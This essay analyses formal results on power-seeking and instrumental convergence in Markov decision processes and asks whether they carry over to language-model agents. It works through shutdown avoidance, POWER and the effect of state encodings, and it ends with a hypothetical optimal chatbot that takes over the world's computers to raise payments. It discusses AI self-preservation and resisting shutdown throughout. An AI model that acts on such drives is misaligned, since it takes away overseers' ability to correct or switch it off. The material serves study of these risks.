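# Power-seeking in small Markov decision processes and in open-ended action spaces

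## Markov decision processes, instrumental convergence and the question of transfer

In research on artificial intelligence, power-seeking means behaviour by which an agent gains or keeps the ability to affect what happens, such as staying switched on, holding resources or keeping options open. Since the late 2000s, several researchers have argued that a very wide range of goals would give a capable AI system reasons to behave this way, whatever its designers intended. This idea, called instrumental convergence, began as an informal argument. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) later proved a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, showing that in many finite, fully specified decision problems, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown is optimal for most goals.

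Many of today's AI agents work in settings quite unlike those problems. They are language models that write code, run it and call other software, and nobody has listed everything that could happen as a result. Whether we can learn anything about them from the formal result depends on its assumptions. Turner and colleagues proved it for Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical reward.

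### A world with four cells

A gridworld is an MDP drawn as a grid. One example is a corridor of four cells, enclosed by walls and labelled X, A, B and C from left to right. The agent starts in A, and X is the shutdown state.

The states are the four cells, and the actions are left, right, up and down. A transition function gives the next state for each state and action. For example, right from A leads to B, left from A leads to X, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. In a stochastic environment, the function gives probabilities for several possible next states. Every move from X leads back to X, which makes X a terminal state. A reward function assigns a number to each cell, and only these numbers represent a goal in the model.

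A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. Four actions in each of four cells make 4⁴ = 256 policies, many of which trace the same path from A. To compare them we need one more number, the discount rate γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the value of its policy is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

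and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats.

Suppose each step in C earns 1, each step in X earns 0.5, and A and B earn nothing. Going right reaches C after two steps and, if the agent stays there, is worth γ²/(1 − γ). Going left reaches X after one step and is worth 0.5γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 these values are 8.1 and 4.5, so the optimal policy goes right. At γ = 0.2 they are 0.05 and 0.125, so the optimal policy goes left and shuts the agent down. The optimal policy switches at γ = 0.5.

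Conventions differ on whether an agent goes on earning reward after it is shut down. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, the terminal state ends an episode and a new one begins. In Turner and colleagues' version, the agent stays in the terminal state and collects that state's reward at every step, so some goals favour shutdown, though few do here. If one cell has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the agent should stay put when the reward is in A, go right when it is in B or C, and go left only when it is in X. Three of these four goals favour staying out of X.

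"Markov" means that what happens next can depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters. If cell B held a button that disabled the shutdown cell, the agent's position would no longer be enough to define the state. The model would need two states for each cell, one with the button pressed and one with it unpressed, for a total of eight.

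The modeller has to make all these choices, and Sutton and Barto call the choice of states and actions "more art than science". In their examples, actions range from setting the voltages on a robot's motors to deciding whether to go to graduate school. One example is a robot that collects soda cans and has just two states, battery high and battery low. If it searches on a low battery, it may run out of charge and shut down until somebody rescues it. The model has no shutdown state and represents this outcome as a step from "low" to "high" with a reward of −3. Another modeller could have made the flat battery a terminal state, which would have created a different decision problem for the same robot.

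### The convergence argument

The informal argument is older than the theorems and much broader. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), illustrates them with a robot whose goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so allowing this scores very badly against its goal. It also has a reason to acquire more space, time, matter and energy, because these help with almost any goal, and its chess goal includes no concern for whoever loses them. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the self-protection argument to a single conditional about chess.

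Omohundro supports the chess robot example with a general argument that self-improving systems will come to act as if they maximized expected utility, the probability-weighted average of a score for outcomes. A system with circular preferences, for example, wastes resources cycling among the same options, and others can exploit it, so it has a reason to remove the flaw.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is less sure of that pressure, because an agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having somewhat incoherent beliefs. Bostrom still reached a similar conclusion about intermediate aims, and gave the instrumental convergence thesis its name and usual wording. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something useful for achieving that goal. According to the thesis, attaining any of several instrumental values "would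 increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Bostrom's candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources.

The case for self-preservation holds only if the agent's goal extends some way into the future and the agent can advance it by continuing to exist. Bostrom also points out that software agents that can copy themselves may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something with the same goals carries on. An agent that faces rivals of similar strength may lose more than it gains by seizing resources.

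Bostrom adds that an agent's behaviour may be hard to predict even when it has convergent reasons and recognizes them, because it may find ways to act on them that nobody else thought of. This can't happen in the corridor, where the only way to avoid shutdown is not to step into X.

### "Would help" and "will pursue"

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom's definition joins with the word "implying". "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for many goals and in many situations. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. For example, money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank tomorrow given the chance to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other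 people, fairness and the rule of law.

In an MDP, the reward function covers everything the agent could care about, including its scruples, and an optimal policy is by definition the best one all things considered. A theorem about optimal policies is therefore stronger than the claim that power would help with one of the agent's goals. If staying out of X is optimal, the agent has no competing concern that could lead it to enter.

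But the theorem also does not show that agents will pursue power, for two reasons. First, it concerns agents that act optimally, and real agents may not. Second, "most reward functions" refers to a count of possible goals, not a forecast of which goals engineers will give a machine or produce in it by training. Predicting those goals requires a further premise about how agents acquire them, and the word "implying" seems to me a poor substitute for that premise.

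Carlsmith's more careful hypothesis, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), is that suitably strategic and intelligent agents that plan will by default have "instrumental incentives to gain and maintain various types of power". An agent can have an incentive without acting on it, and Carlsmith assigns a separate probability to the premise that some deployed systems will seek power.

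The claim that power would help an agent is of limited use for predicting what the agent will do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) proves that if one of two options leaves open everything the other does and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to choose it. Survival roughly fits this description, since an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. Most real choices do not fit it, because each option opens some possibilities and closes others. In those cases, we often cannot say which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

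Thorstad also distinguishes a much stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Avoiding one cell of a corridor is far less extreme behavior, and evidence for the weaker claim does not automatically support the stronger one.

### An agent without a map

Tarsney describes how developers turn a language model into an agent. A user states an objective in ordinary language, the model draws up a plan, and software carries it out and feeds the results back so that the model can revise the plan. For example, an agent asked to find out why a website is slow and fix it might read files, write a script, run it, look at the output and try something else.

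| | Corridor agent | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States | Four cells, listed in advance | Whatever in the files, machines and people involved could matter later; no list exists |
| Goal | One number per cell | A written request, plus whatever dispositions training produced |
| Shutdown | One permanent state, one move away | A closed window, a killed process, a time limit or a replacement model; other copies may keep running |
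| Actions | Four moves | Any text, including programs that take further actions |
| Behaviour | Optimal for a known reward function | Learned, and not known to be optimal for any particular reward function |

We could check all 256 policies in the corridor by hand, but with 95 printable characters there are about 6 × 10¹⁹⁷ possible commands of a hundred characters, which is finite but far too many to check. The greater difficulty is that nobody knows what most of those commands would do, and that one command can create a program that issues others for weeks.

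### Three questions about transfer

The question of whether the result for small MDPs carries over to agents like this one may be about whether the theorems' premises hold in open-ended settings, which is a matter of mathematics and modelling. Tarsney observes that the existing theorems make fairly specific assumptions about goals, in particular that the agent maximizes, or has been trained to maximize, a discounted sum of rewards that arrive separately at each time. They also make substantial assumptions about the situations the agent faces. Even if some gigantic finite MDP describes the coding agent, since any computer has finitely many configurations, somebody still has to show that this MDP has the structure the proofs require. Where a premise fails, the theorem is still true but does not apply.

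Whether the theorems' predictions hold for trained agents is an empirical question, and its answer can differ from the answer to whether the theorems apply to those agents. A language model might resist shutdown because it learned from text full of people and fictional robots that do so. The prediction would then be correct for reasons unrelated to counting reward functions. The prediction could also fail, because training might reliably produce goals from the minority that accept shutdown. Thorstad notes that Turner and colleagues' model leaves out value learning and training environments. Turner and colleagues did not claim to have covered these, and wrote that they expected future work to extend the theory to "learned, real-world policies". Shutdown tests on language models provide evidence about the prediction, but resistance in a test doesn't establish why a model resists.

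*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives one reason to think that behaviour in gridworlds is evidence about other agents. It presents a set of test environments on grids of at most ten by ten cells and suggests treating such environments as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a very simple world is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. An algorithm that passes may still fail in a more complicated world. Failures can also be hard to interpret. Some of the environments score the agent on a safety criterion hidden from it, and Leike and colleagues expected their two learning agents to fail there because neither had any mechanism for dealing with the problem. A language model, by contrast, starts with a great deal of information about what people want and what off switches are for, which might make it safer than a gridworld agent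 or only better at avoiding being switched off.

All three questions depend on the same five factors, and the three-to-one count in the corridor gives an idea of how much each could matter. The first is the list of states. If shutdown is redrawn as ten connected cells that the agent can enter but never leave, ten single-cell goals favour going in and three favour staying out. The second is the weighting of reward functions. The count treats all four goals as equally likely, which does not fit designers who reward shutdown half the time. The third is the shutdown action. The corridor agent can avoid X by its own moves, but if a person outside can cut the power at any moment, no move in the corridor prevents it. The fourth is the action space. If the agent can write new moves for itself, nobody can say in advance which of them lead to X. The fifth is whether the goal is learned. An agent trained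 only in corridors with the reward at the right-hand end may have learned to reach the reward or to go right, and we cannot tell from its behaviour in training which it will do when the corridor is reversed.

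## How power-seeking is derived in a small decision process

The three-to-one count in the corridor covered only goals that reward a single cell. Turner and colleagues wanted a result for every reward function on any finite MDP with the right structure. They first describe what an agent can do, without referring to a goal. Then they measure how useful those possibilities are across many goals, and finally they compare each goal with shuffled versions of itself.

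The main example has eight states. From a start state S, the agent can go left into one room, right into another, or into a shutdown state X that it can never leave. Each room has an entry state (ℓ₀ or r₀) and two further states (ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ on the left, r₁ and r₂ on the right). The agent can't return to S from either room, but within each room it can move back and forth between the two further states. It can also stay in ℓ₁, r₁ or r₂ indefinitely. The only difference between the rooms is that the agent can't stay in ℓ₂, because every move from there leads back to ℓ₁.

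### Visit distributions

A policy and a starting state determine how often the agent visits each state. Turner and colleagues record this in a visit distribution, a list with one number per state. A visit t steps in the future counts as γᵗ, and in a stochastic environment the list contains expected values. In the corridor, the policy of going right from A and staying in C has the visit distribution

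A: 1, B: γ, C: γ²/(1 − γ), X: 0

and the policy of going left has 1 for A and γ/(1 − γ) for X. To get the value of a policy, we multiply each number by the reward of that state and add up the results. This gives the same values as before, but now the lists depend only on the environment and the rewards only on the goal. We can therefore compare what two states allow an agent to do before saying anything about what it wants.

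An agent in X has one visit distribution available. An agent in ℓ₁ has two, since it can stay there or alternate between ℓ₁ and ℓ₂. An agent in r₁ has three, since it can stay there, move to r₂ and stay there, or alternate between the two. Turner and colleagues ignore the third option because it is never better than staying in whichever state has the higher reward. Alternating between ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ matters because it is the only way to keep visiting ℓ₂.

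### The POWER formula

In everyday speech, a person with power can achieve many different things. The matching quantity in an MDP is the optimal value of a state, V*(s, γ), averaged over a distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues make two corrections to this average. It includes the reward R(s) of the state the agent is already in, which the agent can no longer affect, so they subtract it. The average also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because the discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. Without the current visit they add up to γ/(1 − γ), and dividing by this total gives

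POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The result is the reward per step that an optimal agent can expect in the future. An action seeks more POWER than another if the state it leads to has higher POWER on average.

Suppose that the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In X there is nothing to choose, so the agent gets whatever reward X happens to have, which is 1/2 on average. In r₁ the agent can spend all its future steps in the better of two states. The higher of two random numbers is below x only if both are, which has probability x², and this gives an average of 2/3. (For the highest of n numbers the average is n/(n + 1).)

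Starting in ℓ₁, the agent stays there if ℓ₁ has the higher reward and alternates between ℓ₂ and ℓ₁ if ℓ₂ does. On odd-numbered steps it therefore gets the higher of the two rewards, which averages 2/3, and on even-numbered steps it gets the reward of ℓ₁, which averages 1/2. Each even-numbered step counts γ times as much as the step before it, so POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

| State | What the agent can do | POWER | At γ = 0.1 | At γ = 0.9 |
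| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | Stay | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ℓ₁ | Stay, or visit ℓ₂ every other step | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| r₁ | Stay, or move to r₂ and stay there | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An agent that cares only about the next step is almost as well off in ℓ₁ as in r₁, because both offer a choice of two next states. The missing loop matters more as the agent gives more weight to future rewards.

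These numbers depend on the reward distribution. If we were certain that the agent's only reward was in X, X would have a POWER of 1 and r₁ a POWER of 0. To say that X "really" offers less power than r₁, Turner and colleagues needed a claim that does not depend on picking one distribution.

### Shuffled goals and the meaning of "most"

Power-seeking is derived by shuffling rewards among states. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that this shuffling can produce. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a small example with three possible outcomes, based on Pac-Man, a video game in which the player moves through a maze and avoids ghosts. Pac-Man can go left and die at once, or go right, survive and get either a cherry or an apple. If a goal gives these outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, its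 orbit has six members.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Die |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Die |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survive |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survive |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survive |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survive |

Two of the six goals favour death and four favour survival. We can also show this without listing all six. If a goal gives death the highest utility, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry produces a goal that favours survival, and so does swapping those of death and the apple. Applying each swap separately to the two death-favouring goals produces four different goals, so at least twice as many goals favour survival as death. The argument works for any three different utilities, and Turner and Tadepalli build on it to extend the result to agents that do not act optimally.

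Turner and colleagues describe this as a vote among the members of an orbit. Something holds for "most" reward functions, in their sense, if at least as many members of every orbit are strictly for it as strictly against it. Indifferent members are not counted. With utilities of 10, 10 and 0, for example, survival is strictly better under one member of the orbit, and death is as good as one of the fruits under the other two. A goal that values all three outcomes equally is the only member of its orbit, so the count is zero on both sides. This still satisfies the definition, so "most" can be weaker than it sounds.

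Tarsney found a similar limit in a different framework, decision trees with arbitrary scores for the final outcomes. If one set of options contains a shuffled copy of another, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the first set as the second, but not always more likely.

Every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit, so if a claim holds in every orbit, no region of especially safe goals is exempt from it. Turner and colleagues also shuffle whole distributions of reward functions. Shuffling leaves a distribution of independent uniform rewards unchanged, so its orbit has one member and the vote becomes a plain comparison, like the one in the table of POWER values. But the vote, like the count in the corridor, gives every goal in an orbit the same weight.

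In the eight-state example, we can swap each state in the left room with its counterpart in the right room. Everything the agent can do on the left then has a copy on the right, where the agent can also stay in r₂. If a goal makes going left better than going right, the swapped version of that goal makes going right better. Different goals have different swapped versions, because a second swap restores the original. So at least as many goals favor going right as favor going left.

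Left can lose to right, because some goals favour right both before and after the swap. Suppose r₂ has a reward of 1, ℓ₁ has 0.8 and all other states have 0. At γ = 0.9, going right is worth 8.1 and going left about 6.5. After the swap, ℓ₂ has the reward of 1 and r₁ has 0.8. Going right is then worth about 6.5 and going left only about 4.3, because the agent can collect the larger reward only every other step.

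These votes compare two things at a time, and different goals may make up each majority. Most goals give ℓ₁ at least as much POWER as X, and most give r₁ at least as much as ℓ₁, but Turner and colleagues note that this does not imply that most goals rank all three in that order.

### Keeping options open at every discount rate

Their Proposition 6.9 turns the swapping argument into a general result about two actions available in the same state. Call them the wide action and the narrow action. The main condition is that some way of swapping states in pairs must turn every visit distribution available after the narrow action into one that is available after the wide action. The proposition then has two conclusions, each with a further condition:

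- The wide action leads to at least as much POWER for most reward distributions, as long as the agent cannot return to its current state after the narrow action.
- The wide action is optimal at least as often for most reward distributions, as long as the agent can reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of them (or an action with the same effects) in its current state.

Both conclusions hold at every discount rate. The reverse claims are false if the wide action also offers something that has no copy on the narrow side and is the best choice for some goal.

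Going right in the eight-state example meets all these conditions. Turner gave an everyday example in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Before a shopping trip, you can phone a friend and either ask for a lift or say that you never want to see them again. After the second call, you can still do almost everything you could do after the first, but you can't get a lift. Turner also called the condition "pretty delicate", because one part of the environment has to fit exactly inside another.

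The required copy doesn't exist for the shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' own example. An agent that chooses shutdown stays in one state from the first step onwards, while an agent that goes left has to pass through ℓ₀ first, so the left room contains no copy of shutdown's visit distribution. Thorstad therefore overstates the result when he says the example proves that, at any discount rate, going left is optimal at least as often as shutting down for most reward functions. Suppose that seven of the eight states have a reward of 1 and the remaining one has 0. If the 0 is in the shutdown state, X, going left is better. If it is in ℓ₀ or ℓ₁, shutting down is better, because an agent in the left room has to visit both. If it is anywhere else, the two are equally good. At every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, shutting down is thus better for two of these eight reward functions,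 and going left is better for only one.

### Why shutdown loses when only the long run counts

The result about shutdown comes from a different theorem, about agents that maximize their average reward per step over an infinite future, which corresponds to γ = 1. A bad entry hall makes no difference to such an agent, since it passes through only once. Its average reward depends only on the share of time it spends in each state after settling into a pattern. Starting from S, it can settle in X, ℓ₁, r₁ or r₂, or it can alternate between the two further states of either room.

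Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run patterns. The larger set must contain a copy of the smaller one under a swap of states, and neither set may share states with any pattern outside the two sets that could be uniquely best for some goal. If both conditions hold, then for most reward functions, ending up in the larger set is optimal at least as often as ending up in the smaller one. These conditions are much easier to satisfy than those of Proposition 6.9, because the routes no longer have to match. For example, an agent that can move around three similar rooms has three similar sets of long-run patterns.

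Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state where the agent can stay forever. If the agent can reach at least one other such state, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else at least as often as in that state. If it can reach at least two others, the reverse is false. In the example, whenever X has the best long-run reward, swapping its reward with r₁'s gives a goal for which r₁ is best.

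This applies to any place where an agent can stop. A robot that can stand still in the centre of a room will tend not to settle there, though it may well cross that spot on its way elsewhere. But an agent cannot leave a terminal state such as shutdown, so it must never enter one if it is to end up anywhere else. The corollary therefore implies that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown altogether.

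The size of the majority depends on how many alternatives there are. With independent uniform rewards, shutdown is the best long-run outcome for a quarter of goals in the corridor and for about 24% in the eight-state example. In Pac-Man, Turner and colleagues count thousands of long-run patterns that the player can reach only by avoiding the nearest ghost. The number is so high partly because they assume the "game over" screen shows the final position, so each way of losing is a separate state. Turner agreed on AXRP that if every ending had the same "game over" screen, average-optimal policies need not prefer staying alive.

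Randomness can also block the corollary. If a ghost moves at random and its position is part of the state, no policy can guarantee that the game ends in a particular configuration. The agent's long-run patterns are then mixtures of many final states, and none of these patterns is a copy of certain death. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their similarity condition hard to satisfy. On AXRP, Turner said he expected a slightly weaker conclusion to hold if the copies were only approximate, because a tiny change to the probabilities should not invalidate the whole result. Neither the paper nor the interview contains a proof of this.

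### When the optimal action is not the powerful one

Defining POWER as an average of optimal values does not guarantee that optimal policies seek POWER, as Turner and colleagues show with a counterexample in an appendix. An agent chooses between two actions, with γ = 1 and independent uniform rewards. The first action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the second, but it is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, compared with 2/3 for the second.

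The state with more POWER gives access to every worthwhile long-run pattern that the other state does, plus an extra option. Most goals have no use for that option, so for them the more powerful state is a detour. On AXRP, Turner compared this to a person who can teleport to every place on Earth except one. Adding the last place would increase the person's power, but almost everyone would rather go straight to where they want to be. POWER is a mean, so a large gain for a few goals can raise it, whereas the probability that an action is optimal depends only on how many goals favour it.

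Reversible actions cause a related problem. Suppose that all rewards lie between b and c, and that two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty. Turner and colleagues prove that the POWER of the two states can then differ by at most

(c − b)(1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The agent gives up almost nothing by making a move it can immediately undo. In the corridor, with independent uniform rewards, the POWER of A, B and C approaches 4/5 as γ approaches 1, while that of X remains 1/2. For a patient agent, POWER is therefore much higher when it is on than when it is off, but nearly the same in every cell.

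In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that this makes POWER a poor guide to behaviour. When γ is close to 1, seeking POWER means preferring reversible actions to irreversible ones. If the only reversible action is to stay in place, an agent that seeks POWER will stay there forever. The commenter's example was a car on a one-way street whose last stop represents shutdown.

Suppose there are five places to stop, with independent uniform rewards, and that the car can wait at any of them but never go back. In the limit as γ approaches 1, POWER is 5/6 at the first stop and 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2 at the later ones, so waiting is always the most POWER-seeking action. But the first stop is the best for only a fifth of goals, and for the other four fifths the car should drive on. Driving on is also better for three quarters of goals from the second stop and for two thirds from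 the third.

Turner replied that Theorem 6.13 is right about where the car ends up. For most goals, it is optimal to stop somewhere before the end of the street, even though driving on from any of the first three stops is also optimal for most goals. The theorem does not imply that the car will wait, because the choice between waiting and driving does not meet its conditions. A car that waits can still reach every stop that a car that drives on can reach, so the two sets of outcomes overlap. Turner agreed that the example shows how POWER-seeking and optimal behaviour can differ, and that the paper should have explained this better.

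The commenter also asked for a simple description of the environments to which the main claim applies. Turner answered that it applies to environments with a fork, where two actions lead to sets of long-run patterns that share no states, and one set contains a copy of the other. The branch with the larger set tends both to have more POWER and to be optimal for an agent that maximizes average reward. Turner focused on survival because a dead agent can do none of the things a living one can, so the choice between living and dying usually provides a fork.

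I think the reply successfully defends the theorems, but it also considerably narrows the claim in the paper's title, because "optimal policies tend to seek power" is true at forks and can be false on an ordinary one-way street.

POWER also assumes that the agent knows how to use its options. Turner and colleagues point out that you could follow a policy that picks the winning lottery ticket, though nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery. They describe an agent that chooses between two branches, each with 10^(10^10) actions. In the left branch, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. In the right branch, one action leads to a third outcome, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. The right branch has more POWER because it offers three outcomes instead of two. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two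 rare actions, so in practice it has more control in the left branch.

To handle such cases, they define a second version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows about instead of the optimal one. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2 at the start. This rises to 3/4 once it has found three of the five outcomes, and to 5/6 once it knows all five. An agent can therefore gain power by learning, without moving to a better state. Under the second definition, an agent that knows three outcomes seeks power by going left, whereas under the original it would do so by going right.

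### Shutdown and resources

Turner and colleagues proved that in a finite, fully observed MDP, most reward functions make it average-optimal to avoid a terminal state when the agent can settle elsewhere. This result is exact at γ = 1, and only part of it extends to agents that discount the future. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave to future work whether avoiding shutdown also tends to be optimal at discount rates near 1.

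In their discussion they go further and write that "average-optimal agents would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". The condition "if physically possible" matters because an agent like the one in the corridor can only decline to shut itself down. Stopping somebody else from switching it off requires an MDP that contains that person, the switch and a way to interfere.

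Turner and colleagues then explicitly conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Thorstad objects that they take this step "without extended argument", and the theorems do not supply one. The POWER formula measures the prospects of a single agent. Other people appear only as part of the rules that determine the next state, so the formula does not show whether they lose anything when the agent gains. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower others.

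The results on reversible actions make the conjecture harder to support. If a patient agent can quickly regain a resource it gives up, its POWER is almost the same with or without that resource. An argument for hoarding would have to be about resources that are hard to recover, perhaps because another agent will take them first, and a theory of that kind of loss would need to include competitors.

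Tarsney's framework partly supports the milder claim that agents will want resources. If an option improves an agent's chances of getting the outcome it prefers, whatever that outcome is, then any agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes will almost surely choose it, even at a small risk of something bad. Money, energy and computing power come close to fitting this description, though Tarsney admits that it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to treat them as useful for every end.

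Taking resources from other people fits much less well, because it usually removes some options, such as cooperating with them. Thorstad cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. The net effect depends on what those humans could offer or threaten. The eight-state example contains no humans, so we can't use it to determine that effect.

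Turner similarly said on AXRP that the paper by itself should not significantly change people's views about real-world AI risk, because it assumes optimal policies and full observability.

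## How the list of states creates or removes the tendency

In the corridor, the eight-state example and Pac-Man, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown partly because the modeller represented shutdown as a single state. The modeller could have used several, since it is up to the modeller which differences in the world count as different states for the agent. This choice is called the state encoding. Under another encoding of the same situation, the tendency to avoid shutdown can disappear or reverse.

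### One death or eight

In Turner and Tadepalli's example, Pac-Man could die, get a cherry or get an apple, and four of the six ways to shuffle three utilities favoured survival. Suppose that the "game over" screen now comes in k colours, and that Pac-Man can pick the colour by choosing how to die. This makes k + 2 outcomes. If all the utilities differ, the highest one falls on each outcome equally often, so the share of shufflings that favour death is

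k/(k + 2)

| Distinguishable deaths | Ways to shuffle the utilities | Ways that favour death | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 24 | 12 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 120 | 72 | 3/5 |
| 8 | 3,628,800 | 2,903,040 | 4/5 |

When the only change to the game is the colour of a screen and goals are counted as before, two colours are enough to produce a tie.

The extra colours make death more likely to be the best choice only if Pac-Man controls which one he gets. If the game picks the colour at random, the expected utility of dying is the average of the k colours' utilities. With independent utilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, death is then the best choice with probability 1/4 + 1/(12k), which is 1/3 for one colour and 26% for eight. In this case, adding colours makes death slightly less likely to be best, because the average of many random numbers is rarely very high.

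The goals' utilities also have to depend on the colour. If each of the six original goals gives every colour the utility it gave to death, each goal leads to the same choice as before, and the share that favours death stays at 1/3 however many colours there are. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, proved a general result of this kind. They use bisimulation, a standard notion under which two states are equivalent if they earn the same rewards and every action leads from both to equivalent states with the same probabilities. Merging equivalent states does not change the longest average time that any near-optimal policy takes to reach shutdown.

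Splitting a state into identical copies has no effect on an agent whose reward function we know. But it changes how many shuffled versions of a reward function favor each option, because shuffling gives the copies different utilities.

### A blog that nobody reads

The commenter who raised the one-way street also described a student who writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller includes the blog's text in the state, two different sequences of actions can no longer lead to the same state, even though the blog affects nothing else.

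A two-step example shows how the list of states affects the theorems. An agent has two buttons, 0 and 1, and makes two presses. Pressing 0 first permanently disconnects the buttons, which represents shutdown. If the agent presses 1 first, the buttons stay connected, and the second press leaves a lamp dark (0) or lights it (1). The agent then stays in the final state forever.

```
Without a record of the presses

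start --0--> off
start --1--> on --0--> dark
                --1--> lit

With a record of the presses

start --0--> off [0] --0--> off [00]
                     --1--> off [01]
start --1--> on  [1] --0--> dark [10]
                     --1--> lit [11]
```

Without the record, one final state lies on the "off" side and two lie on the "on" side. In the long run, two thirds of shuffled goals favour staying connected. With independent uniform rewards, POWER is 1/2 after pressing 0 and 2/3 after pressing 1.

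With the record, each side has two final states and a POWER of 2/3. If we swap every state in the upper half of the tree with its counterpart in the lower half, every goal that favours 1 becomes a goal that favours 0, and vice versa. The vote is therefore tied in every orbit and at every discount rate. The same holds for a longer tree, as long as every state before the end has the same number of branches. A disconnected agent then has the same POWER as a connected one, which is why the commenter thought POWER no longer matched the ordinary idea of power.

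Turner accepted the calculation but objected that the record keeps logging an agent's choices even after an explosion has destroyed the agent, which a security camera would not do. The commenter replied that such a record could exist without anyone deliberately adding it. If a world is deterministic and its laws are reversible, a complete description of the present is enough to work out the past, including, with some exceptions, which actions the agent chose. A state that gives the position of every atom could then work like the blog, and describing the world precisely would produce the regular tree.

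Turner also answered that if a reward function ignores the record, "off [00]" and "off [01]" earn the same reward, and the two-thirds majority returns. The tie appears only when we also count goals about the record itself, such as a goal that rewards every record beginning with 01. Goals of this kind can make any behaviour optimal, even a robot's constant twitching. Turner expected people to give agents more structured goals, so he still expected instrumental convergence in practice. His conclusion therefore depends on how reward functions are weighted rather than on the list of states.

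Extra detail can also strengthen the tendency. Suppose the agent makes ten presses instead of two, and each press after the first sets the lamp again if the buttons are still connected.

| What the state records | Distinct results after pressing 0 first | Distinct results after pressing 1 first | Share of shuffled goals that favour staying connected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every press | 512 | 512 | 1/2 |
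| Only the present condition: off, dark or lit | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Every setting of the lamp so far | 1 | 512 | 512/513, or 99.8% |

Turner found the same ordering in a larger example, in which an agent flips pixels in an image. The tendency disappears when the states record what the agent did and is overwhelming when they record what the agent saw. This is because a disconnected agent can still choose which button to press, but its choice no longer affects what it sees.

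Even a full record of actions produces a tie only if every state offers the same number of actions. In chess, the number of legal moves varies by position. When a chess program scores positions with random numbers, versions that search deeper still beat shallower ones, a result known as the Beal effect. A branch with more continuations is more likely to contain a very high random number, so the program tends to choose positions where it has many moves available, and these are usually good positions.

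### A chatbot that nobody can interrupt

The commenter's more realistic example was a chatbot that works as a salesperson. Each episode is one conversation with a customer, and the state is all the text either of them has written. If the state also includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window, the states again form the regular tree.

Turner agreed that POWER is then the same on every branch and saw no problem with this, because such a chatbot cannot gain or lose the ability to write. The commenter replied that a sufficiently capable chatbot might still manipulate the customer, seize control of other computers and stop anyone from interfering.

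The commenter changed the encoding. The state now gives the position of every atom in an Earth-like world, and at each step the chatbot's text appears somewhere in that world. The reward is the amount the customer pays. If some message would set off a takeover of most of the world's computers and thereby secure enormous payments, an optimal chatbot would send that message or another that does at least as well.

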